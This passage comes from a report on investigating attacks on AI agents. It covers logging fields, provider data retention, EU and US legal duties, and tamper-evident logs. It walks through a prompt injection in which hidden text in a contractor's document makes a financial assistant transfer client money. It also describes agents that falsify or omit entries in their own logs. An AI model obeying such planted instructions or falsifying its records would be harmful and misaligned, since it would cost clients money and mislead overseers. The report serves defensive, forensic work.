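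OpenClaw never saves the context window that it assembles for each call. Investigators have to approximate it from settings, memory files and earlier messages, all of which may have changed since. The transcript records the agent's own edits to its memory files, so investigators can recover some earlier versions, but it does not record edits that a user or an intruder made outside the agent. In long conversations, OpenClaw also replaces older messages with a summary and marks the place in the transcript. Investigators should not assume that the model still had the full text after that point.

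Transcripts can also mislead about who gave an instruction. OpenClaw can start temporary helper agents, and it labels the main agent's instructions to them as user messages. Someone who reads only the helper's transcript could blame the human user for those instructions. The parent session's records show where they came from.

Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request could leave different traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file that it checks periodically. A missing scheduled task is therefore weak evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts were the same from run to run.

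Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. That study recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging and partly, Gruber and Hilgert suggest, because the researchers had not looked for this kind of evidence. OpenClaw keeps a detailed transcript because its developers chose to, so investigators cannot count on finding one in other agents.

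### What a log of one model call needs

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and companies to list what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. The list includes the full context, the origin and version of outside data, every read and write to the agent's memory, the tools available to the agent, and the tools it used. It also includes the identity behind each tool call, since an agent may act with a user's permissions or its own. The paper calls the scheme preliminary, and it is based on expert judgement rather than trials with real incidents. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but the paper notes that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegated tasks.

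Many companies will instead follow a technical standard. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the operating data that software produces. Its conventions for generative AI specify separate records for model calls, document searches and tool calls. The table compares what an investigator would need with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026. "Default" means that the software should normally record the field when the information is available, and "opt-in" means that someone has to turn on recording for that field.

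| Field | What it helps establish | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Times, call and conversation identifiers | The order of events and which records belong together | Default |
| Model requested and model that answered | Which model was responsible | Default, by name only |
| Randomness settings | How to repeat the call | Default |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions | Opt-in |
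| All input messages, in order | Whether injected text reached the model | Opt-in |
| Search query and retrieved documents | Where the injected text came from | Opt-in; a document's identifier and relevance score are enough |
| Version or hash of each document | What the document said at the time | No dedicated field |
| Tools available to the model | What it could have done | Opt-in |
| Tool call | What it tried to do, and what happened | Name by default; arguments and result opt-in |
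| The model's answer | What the user or the software received | Opt-in |
| Identity and permissions behind a tool call | On whose authority it acted | No dedicated field |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether an earlier session planted the instruction | No dedicated field |

By default, the log records that a call took place, which model answered and how much text passed through it, but not the text itself. Leaving the text out makes sense because prompts can be very long and often contain personal information, and a company may not want every engineer who monitors performance to read its clients' financial questions. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under tighter access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. This would also suit investigators if the stored text stays unchanged and the company keeps it for as long as it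 keeps the log.

Even a company that opts in can lose the passage investigators need. The conventions allow software to shorten or filter messages, which could cut off instructions near the end of a long document. Monitoring systems also often save only a sample of records to reduce costs, and the sample may not include the relevant call.

The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them there by 21 August. An investigator should therefore find out which version a product followed and which options its operator had switched on.

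### How an ordinary log can omit the attack

The advisory firm that sued its contractor could show the court the text of the document containing the hidden instructions. If the firm had kept only the default records, its log would have shown when the search, the model call and the transfer took place, but it would not have identified the contractor's document. The amount and destination of the transfer would have had to come from other records, such as the bank's.

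The firm might also log each client's message and the assistant's reply, as an ordinary website might. On that afternoon, a client asked how their savings were doing and received a harmless summary. The website logged the question before the software added the retrieved passages, so the log lacks the text that carried the attack, even though the conversation looks complete. Murtuza found a similar gap in LM Studio, whose saved conversations can differ from the formatted text that the model receives. That text appears in a live log, which is lost unless someone saves it to a file.

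If the firm had opted in to recording retrieved documents, the log might list the contractor's document as "doc_456" with a relevance score of 0.87, which would narrow the search considerably. But if the contractor replaced the document with a clean version the next day, an investigator who opens doc_456 a week later will find nothing wrong with it. A hash in the log would show that the document had changed, but the firm could not use it to recover the old wording. The firm would need a log of the text itself or a snapshot of the retrieval store from before the change.

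By default, the log records the number of input tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. The firm can use this number to partly check its reconstruction of the context. If it rebuilds the context from the documents it still has and gets 5,200 tokens when the log shows 6,140, the reconstruction is wrong or incomplete. A matching count would support the reconstruction but not prove it, because different texts can have the same number of tokens.

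### A correct source without a proven link

Even a log that contains every document may not show which one the agent relied on when it acted. Many agents cite their sources with short labels such as "in-3", which may refer to different documents in different runs. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the list that connects these labels to records is missing.

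Yun and colleagues used AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents carry out tasks while an attacker tries to plant instructions in the documents they read. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the software prompted the agent to explain the action and list the inputs behind it. From 694 completed runs, the researchers selected 96 candidates, half with an attack and half without, regardless of whether any attack had succeeded. They then applied a fixed rule to pick one action and one value, such as an account number, from each candidate. The rule worked in 64 cases, which covered 13 banking tasks.

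In one case the agent read a bill that contained the recipient's account number, then sent money to that account and gave "in-3" as its basis. The test asks three things about such an action:

- Did the value appear in the user's genuine request?
- Which earlier outside records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

Anyone can answer the second question by searching the records for the account number. The third also requires the lookup list that says "in-3" was the bill. Let $H$ be the set of earlier records that contain the value, $B$ the set of labels the agent cited, and $m$ the lookup list, which turns a label $b$ into a record. The answer to the third question is

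$$J = H \cap \{m(b) : b \in B\},$$

the records that contain the value and that the agent also cited. Without $m$, an honest analyst must usually answer that the evidence is insufficient. There are exceptions. If no earlier record contains the value, the answer is that there are none, and if the agent left out the citation field, the analyst can report that. These exceptions covered 36 of the 64 cases. The other 28 could not be resolved without the list.

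Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, played the analyst. They read every case with and without the list, and with either the original labels or meaningless random ones, for a total of 512 readings. Yun and colleagues scored each answer twice, once against the complete record and once against the evidence the analyst had received. The results for the 28 unresolved cases with the original labels were as follows.

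| Answer about the citation | Sonnet, no list | Sonnet, with list | Luna, no list | Luna, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to decide | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct and supported | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported, but matched the complete record | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The cases in the last row are also counted in the row above it. Without the list, Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. But it named a cited source in 26 of the 28 cases where the evidence could not support one, and 22 of those 26 answers were true. In the example with the bill, Sonnet guessed correctly without the list. With the list, it gave the same answer, and another person could check it.

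Guessing works well here because agents usually cite the record that contains the value, as they did in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four, an analyst who relied on this pattern would have named the wrong document, which in the lawsuit against the contractor could mean accusing the wrong supplier. The contractor's lawyer could also reasonably ask how the firm's expert knew what "in-3" meant, and saying that it was the obvious candidate would be a poor answer even if it was true.

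Across all 64 cases, the list raised the number of answers that the evidence justified from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement with the complete record rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna, so an evaluation that checked only whether answers were true would have missed most of the benefit. When Yun and colleagues gave each of the 13 tasks equal weight, the share of justified answers rose by about 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (95% interval 0.3 to 30). The benefit is therefore fairly clear for Sonnet but uncertain for Luna, whose interval included zero with random labels.

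A second model's opinion did not solve the problem, because without the list both models gave the same true but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. In an earlier part of the study, with another 512 readings, the agent's own explanation did not help an analyst find the records containing the value. Correct answers fell from 60 to 55 for Luna and from 64 to 63 for Sonnet when the explanation was added to the tool log alone.

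A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels gave the justified answer every time. The two models still made 12 to 16 errors in 64 cases, even with the full list. For this kind of question, an investigator should use such a program, or at least check a model's answers with one.

Yun and colleagues removed the lists on purpose, so their figures do not show how often real systems lose them. They tested no human investigators, and all the cases came from one simulated bank. They advise saving the lookup list for each run with the records and keeping it when the records are exported, and this advice does not depend on the exact numbers. A saved list proves only what the agent cited, not what caused the action.

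### What practitioners report

Surveys give a rough idea of how prepared organisations are, although they provide little information about individual log fields. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people worldwide in auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leadership or a regulator, while 27% had little or no confidence. The poll also found that 56% did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system during a security incident. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding one.

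These are opinions about readiness, and the confident 43% may be too optimistic. A respondent may know that the company logs its AI system but not that the log leaves out the prompts. A better survey would ask respondents to retrieve the full context of one model call from the previous week.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* is a smaller, more detailed study. Its researchers consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors between January and April 2026, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They then gave a questionnaire with five-point scales to 44 people, 29 of whom had already been consulted. The study is about how such people keep informed about AI risks and incidents, so it is better evidence of the need for shared incident data than of what companies log internally.

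AI also increasingly writes the code that produces the logs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compares code changes by agents and people in established software projects. Agents changed logging code less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects. Where both added log statements, though, agents added 30% more per 1,000 lines of code. Agents failed to follow requests about logging 67% of the time, however specific the instructions were. A firm that asks a coding agent to record retrieved documents should therefore run a test request and confirm that the document's text appears in the log.

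## How long records are kept and who can demand them

Suppose the advisory firm's assistant read the contractor's hidden instructions on 3 March, and the client noticed the missing money on 20 April. The firm has no document text in its log, but its software sent the model provider the full context window with each call, so the provider may once have held the text the firm needs. If the provider deletes such records after 30 days, it deleted its copy by 2 April. The provider may also never have stored the text, or may still have it but refuse to release it without a court order.

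### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Most companies reach a provider's model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send text to the model and receive the answer. The table gives the API terms of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It draws on the documentation of OpenAI and on two pages from the other company, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

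| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Deleted within 30 days; the strongest models require 30-day retention |
| Content flagged as misuse | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
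| Sessions of agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Key-value cache | At most 24 hours on the accelerator's machine | In memory until the cache expires |

These periods are mostly upper limits. Anthropic promises to delete API text within 30 days, but according to its technical documentation, it does not keep conversations by default for most models. A firm that asks for records ten days after an attack may therefore find none. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs "may contain" prompts and responses, so some prompts may be missing.

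How long records last can depend more on the features a firm uses than on the provider it chose. A retrieval store kept on OpenAI's servers stays there until someone deletes it, and OpenAI removes it 30 days after the deletion. An investigator who learns of the deletion within those 30 days should ask OpenAI to preserve what remains, although the terms do not promise that a customer can get it back. Data that the model sends to another company's tool falls under that company's terms.

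Anthropic's exception for flagged content helps only if its automated systems detected the attack. Instructions hidden in an invoice can look like an ordinary payment request, so Anthropic may delete the records of a subtle attack within a month instead of keeping them for two years, as it might for a more obvious one.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention means that a model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for it because they don't want a second company holding their clients' secrets. Both providers require customers to get approval first. OpenAI lets customers apply the setting to a single project, so an investigator has to find out which project sent the call under investigation.

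Providers still keep some data under zero data retention arrangements. Anthropic doesn't extend its arrangement to the agents it hosts, uploaded files or batches of requests, and it may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. According to its help pages, it also retains the results of its safety classifiers for customers with this arrangement. OpenAI also stores data for features that its arrangement doesn't cover. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review because the law requires it to report such material, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

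Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their terms in 2026 because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even for customers with zero data retention. After working with more than 100 customers, it announced an alternative in which conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this scheme entered public beta in November. OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. Its automated checks examine the customer's stored conversations, and OpenAI's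 staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

Customer-held storage is better for an investigator than no storage, but it leaves the only copy with a party that may have an interest in the outcome. If the firm's administrator planted the instructions, that person may also be able to delete the conversations, and the provider would have no copy to compare. The weakest combination is zero data retention at the provider and default logging at the firm, because then neither company keeps the text of the attack.

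### Log duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components of regulated products such as machinery. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use and the input that produced a match.

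Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer whose logs sit on the provider's servers may have little to keep. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

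Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first.

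Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, and it could argue that an emergency rollback is containment and not part of an investigation. Authorities can demand the logs under Article 21 and the training data under Article 74.

None of this helps an investigator yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the rules probably wouldn't apply to the assistant, since the list covers credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not investment advice. The firm might instead have to keep its records under EU financial law, which requires investment firms to keep communications about client orders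 for five years, though it is doubtful that this includes the hidden part of a context window.

### The Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum on how federal prosecutors should evaluate companies' controls over AI, which the government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026).

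Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and of what the people around it ordered, decided, did and were warned about. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche named zero data retention as an example of a choice to examine. Prosecutors should consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of how the system was used, and whether the company kept other evidence. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

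The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It still gives companies a reason to keep records, because prosecutors consider the quality of a company's controls when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms. A firm with zero data retention at its provider would have a good answer about its controls if it logged every context window itself. If it relied on its own software's defaults instead, it would have to explain why nobody can tell what its agent read before moving a client's money.

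Blanche's guidance concerns companies under investigation, so it gives the victim of an attack no right to anyone's records. The Justice Department may revise the guidance, which is too new for anyone to know how strictly prosecutors will apply it.

US federal agencies follow separate rules. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt or audit trail may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it for a decision. Some of these records are "transitory", and the agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them. An attacked agency may therefore have lawfully discarded the prompts that an investigator wants.

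### Litigation holds and lost data

In American civil cases, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. The party then issues a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything that may matter. For the advisory firm, the duty probably began no later than 20 April, when the client complained. Besides sending staff a memo, the firm would need to switch off automatic deletion, copy the retrieval store and the agent's memory, export what the provider still holds, and keep a record of the settings that were in force.

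Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. The court first decides whether the party had a duty to preserve the information at the time, whether it lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether other evidence can restore or replace it. If a firm has lost its log but the provider still has the same text, the rule provides no sanction.

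When the loss is permanent and harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the parties tell the jury about the missing log. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it, and even severe carelessness isn't enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or decide the case against that party.

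Automatic deletion can still hurt a company in court. In the antitrust litigation over Google's Play Store, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats. Google had let each employee decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge later told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. An AI service with a short deletion period faces a similar risk if nobody changes the setting after a complaint.

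Rule 37(e) doesn't penalise a firm for deleting logs before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, or for using a service that never stored them, though a separate law or contract might. According to the official note to the rule, malicious software can destroy evidence despite a party's reasonable efforts. If an attacker wiped a firm's logs, a court may still ask whether the firm knew of the risk and protected itself.

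### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

The best-known dispute over preserving AI records arose from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. They also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations.

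On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. According to OpenAI, the order affected the free, individual paid, and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI said it also affected API customers, except those with zero data retention.

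OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A ChatGPT user who tried to join the case called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang disagreed, because the order required a private company to keep data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit and did not give the data to the government. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection and left the order in place.

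The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from accounts linked to internet domains the publishers had identified.

The parties then disputed which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. When the publishers demanded the whole sample, OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting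 access to the data protected it sufficiently. The copyright litigation was still pending in November 2026.

Wang's 2025 order shows that a judge can suspend a provider's deletion schedule for millions of people, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI was the defendant, and the publishers needed evidence of a pattern across many users. The advisory firm would need records of only a few calls from one afternoon, so its request could be much narrower and raise fewer privacy objections. The firm would also have to act faster than the publishers, who got the order more than a year after the lawsuit began.

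### Records held by another company

The firm can start by asking its provider, because the calls came from its own account. Anthropic's terms for its strongest models allow approved staff to look at retained conversations at a customer's written request. A tamper-proof log records every access, which would help with the chain of custody. Which company to ask depends on how the firm bought the service. If it uses one of these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment and does not go to Anthropic.

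If the firm sues the contractor, it can demand the contractor's relevant records directly. Under Rule 34, a party must produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include data on a cloud server that it has a legal right to obtain. Under Rule 45, the firm's lawyer can subpoena records from a company outside the lawsuit. That company may object that the request is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets.

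Timing is the main weakness of this route. Parties normally cannot send subpoenas until they have met to plan the exchange of evidence, often months after the lawsuit begins, unless the judge allows an earlier request. A company outside the case generally has no duty to preserve records just because it receives a letter asking it to. The firm would do better to negotiate a contract in advance that requires its provider to preserve records as soon as the firm reports an incident.

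The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a further obstacle for a client of the firm. It generally prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the content of messages in response to a civil subpoena unless they have the proper consent, so the client would usually have to get the conversation from the firm. It remains unsettled how far this law, written long before language models, covers conversations with them.

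Under the same Act, criminal investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant. They do not need a judge's approval to require preservation, so they may be able to save a log kept for only 30 days that a civil litigant would lose.

### Records held in another country

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can obtain logs and other data that a US provider controls, even if the provider stores them in Europe or elsewhere abroad. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, someone suing in a German court can ask a US federal court to order a company in the US to hand over evidence. The court may refuse or narrow the request.

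The EU's e-evidence regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 and covers only criminal cases. Previously, a German prosecutor who wanted data from a provider based in Ireland usually had to go through the Irish authorities. Now German authorities can send an order directly to the provider's establishment or legal representative there. The provider normally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. A separate preservation order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30 days, or for longer if a request for the data follows. Countries must allow for fines of up to 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

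A judge must approve orders for the content of communications. These orders are available only for more serious crimes, generally those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation also allows them for certain attacks on information systems, which would help after a break-in at a model's servers. It covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves conversations seems to fit this definition better than an API that stores nothing. The regulation doesn't require providers to collect or keep data before an order arrives.

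An American provider may face conflicting duties, since US law generally forbids it to give message content directly to a foreign government unless the two countries have an agreement allowing it. The regulation lets the provider raise the conflict, and a court in the issuing country then decides whether to uphold the order.

### Data protection limits

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs and keep it no longer than its purpose requires. A prompt to a financial assistant may contain details of a client's income, debts and illnesses, so the firm running the assistant cannot keep every context window forever in case an attack is discovered later. It can rely on its legitimate interest in security to keep logs for a limited time, but it must be able to justify that period.

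Article 17 normally gives people a right to have their data erased, but it makes an exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. After an attack, the firm could therefore refuse to delete the conversation in which the attack occurred. It would have a much weaker case for keeping every other client's conversations, unless it needed them to show how far the attack had spread.

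An American court's preservation order does not by itself give a company grounds under the GDPR to keep personal data. The GDPR recognises a legal obligation as grounds for processing data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member country, so the company needs other grounds, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself. Article 49 permits some transfers abroad, but only if they are necessary for legal claims. American judges take foreign privacy law into account, but since *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) they have been able to order a party to produce evidence even if another country's law forbids it. The company may reduce the conflict by removing names, producing only the relevant calls and asking the judge to restrict access.

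Clients can also use data protection law to obtain evidence. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and they do not have to sue first. Under Article 18, a client can ask the firm to keep data it would otherwise delete if the client needs it for a legal claim. These rights cover only the client's data, so the client may get the conversation and the transaction record but not the contractor's document that caused the transfer.

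## Making logs that reveal tampering

A firm that has kept its logs may still have to show that nobody edited them. As with a model file, a hash computed when the investigation starts cannot rule out an earlier edit by an administrator or an intruder.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to keep a log on a machine that an attacker might capture, using little computation. The attacker cannot read the entries made before the capture, or change or destroy them undetected. Later entries are not protected, because whoever controls the machine decides what it writes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their log of AI agents' actions. If the operator is the party under investigation, it has controlled the machine from the start, so there may be no period for which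 the log is trustworthy.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The last hash therefore depends on every entry in the log. The software must write all entries in one fixed format, since even a stray space would change the hash.

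The example below uses made-up four-character hashes. Real ones usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07, document retrieved | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 14:02:09, model requests transfer of $40,000 | 7a1c | e93b |
| 3 | 14:02:09, policy checks passed | e93b | 15d8 |
| 4 | 14:02:10, transfer carried out | 15d8 | c402 |

Suppose an administrator changes the amount in entry 2 to $4,000. The entry's hash is now 5f06, which doesn't match the stored e93b. If the administrator also replaces the stored hash, it no longer matches the previous hash in entry 3, which is still e93b. Deleting entry 2 causes a similar mismatch, but deleting entry 4, the last one, doesn't, because the first three entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype and tried edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain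 exposed nine edits and missed the one to the final event.

An administrator who can write to the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onward. The new chain is consistent and ends in, say, 8b7e, so nothing in the file reveals the change. To detect it, an investigator needs the original final hash, c402, from someone outside the administrator's control who received it before the change. In the prototype tests, ten logs that departed from the original partway through all passed as valid chains. Comparing them with hashes stored on a blockchain exposed all ten.

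An intruder can rewrite any entries made after the last lodged hash, so the firm has to lodge hashes often. At one event per second, lodging a hash every 100 events leaves at most 100 seconds of the log exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network linked to Ethereum. Lodging one every 1,000 events would cost $0.23 but leave up to about 17 minutes exposed. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

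### Merkle trees and trusted time stamps

To check entry 2 against the final hash of a chain, an investigator needs every later entry as well, which may include other clients' business. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each one to get $a_1$ to $a_4$, then computes

$$b_1 = H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2), \qquad b_2 = H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4), \qquad r = H(b_1 \,\|\, b_2).$$

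The firm lodges only the root, $r$. To prove later that entry 2 belongs to the log, it hands over the entry with $a_1$ and $b_2$. The investigator hashes the entry to get $a_2$, combines it with $a_1$ to get $b_1$, combines that with $b_2$ and compares the result with the lodged root. With four entries in the log, the proof needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore needs about 20, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

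*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on this principle. Outside auditors can make the log's keeper prove that an entry is still there and that the current log extends the one they saw before. In the paper's benchmarks, the log handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second. Merkle trees have also long been used in practice. Certificate Transparency uses them in public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and according to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

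The firm can also send its root to a time-stamping service, which adds the time, signs the root and time together, and returns the result. The service doesn't receive the log itself. A stamp from 3 March proves that the log existed by that date, so nobody can have composed it after the client complained in April. The stamp doesn't prove when the events in the log took place. If the firm invents a log in April and dates the entries 3 March, it can get a valid April stamp.

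Anyone who relies on a time-stamping service has to trust its clock and signing key. A blockchain avoids the need to agree on such a service, but Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a time-stamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already trust one. Either seems enough for a firm with a known regulator. A log that the firm runs for itself is not enough, because *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator. A firm that lodges a hash still has to keep the log itself.

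### What an intact log can omit

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, showed by experiment that a log can lose entries and still pass every check. The system under test approves or refuses each tool call an agent wants to make and adds the decision to a hash chain. In one setting, the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and the log lost seven decisions that the system had already announced. Every chain still passed verification because the loss had only made it shorter.

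The normal setting saves the record before announcing a decision, and announces nothing if the save fails. Shaw tested it in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full storage, and found that no announced decision was missing from the log across 155,946 requests. However, the log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived too late to use, so an entry reading "allowed" doesn't prove that the action took place. Shaw also assumed an honest operator and ran all the tests on one laptop.

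An omission can also be deliberate. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no check of the log alone can rule this out. An agent that sends three approved emails and logs them produces the same log as one that also sends a fourth, unapproved email and leaves it out. Every signature, hash chain and lodged hash is therefore identical too. In an invented teaching example, Zhao adds a mail gateway's record, which shows four emails. This reveals the missing entry, but a person, rather than the agent, may have sent the fourth email from the same account.

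An intact chain also does not show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool that runs a language model, and then made the tool falsify its own log as it worked. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the tool left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

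### Sequence numbers

Numbering requests can reveal that one is missing from the log. Suppose the transaction tool numbers every transfer request as it arrives, and the log contains requests 41, 42 and 44. The gap shows that request 43 is missing, but not what it was or why it is missing. The numbers have to come from a counter that the suspect doesn't control and that every request passes through. If the logging software numbers only the entries it writes, it can skip a request and give the next one the number 43. Someone must also know the latest number, or a log that stops at 42 will look complete.

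Many systems have no common counter. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests a substitute, a statistical method used to count wild animals. The simplest form of the method compares two logs. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log recorded 48 of the 60 actions in the second, or 80%. If it recorded the same share of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together contain 92, so about eight are in neither.

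The study repeatedly shut down and restarted the programs that forward log data. Its estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. The study excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and if those count as failures, the method does not meet the study's own criterion. The simple calculation also assumes that the two logs lose entries independently. An intruder who deletes the same entries from both would make the estimate too low.

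### A record kept outside the agent software

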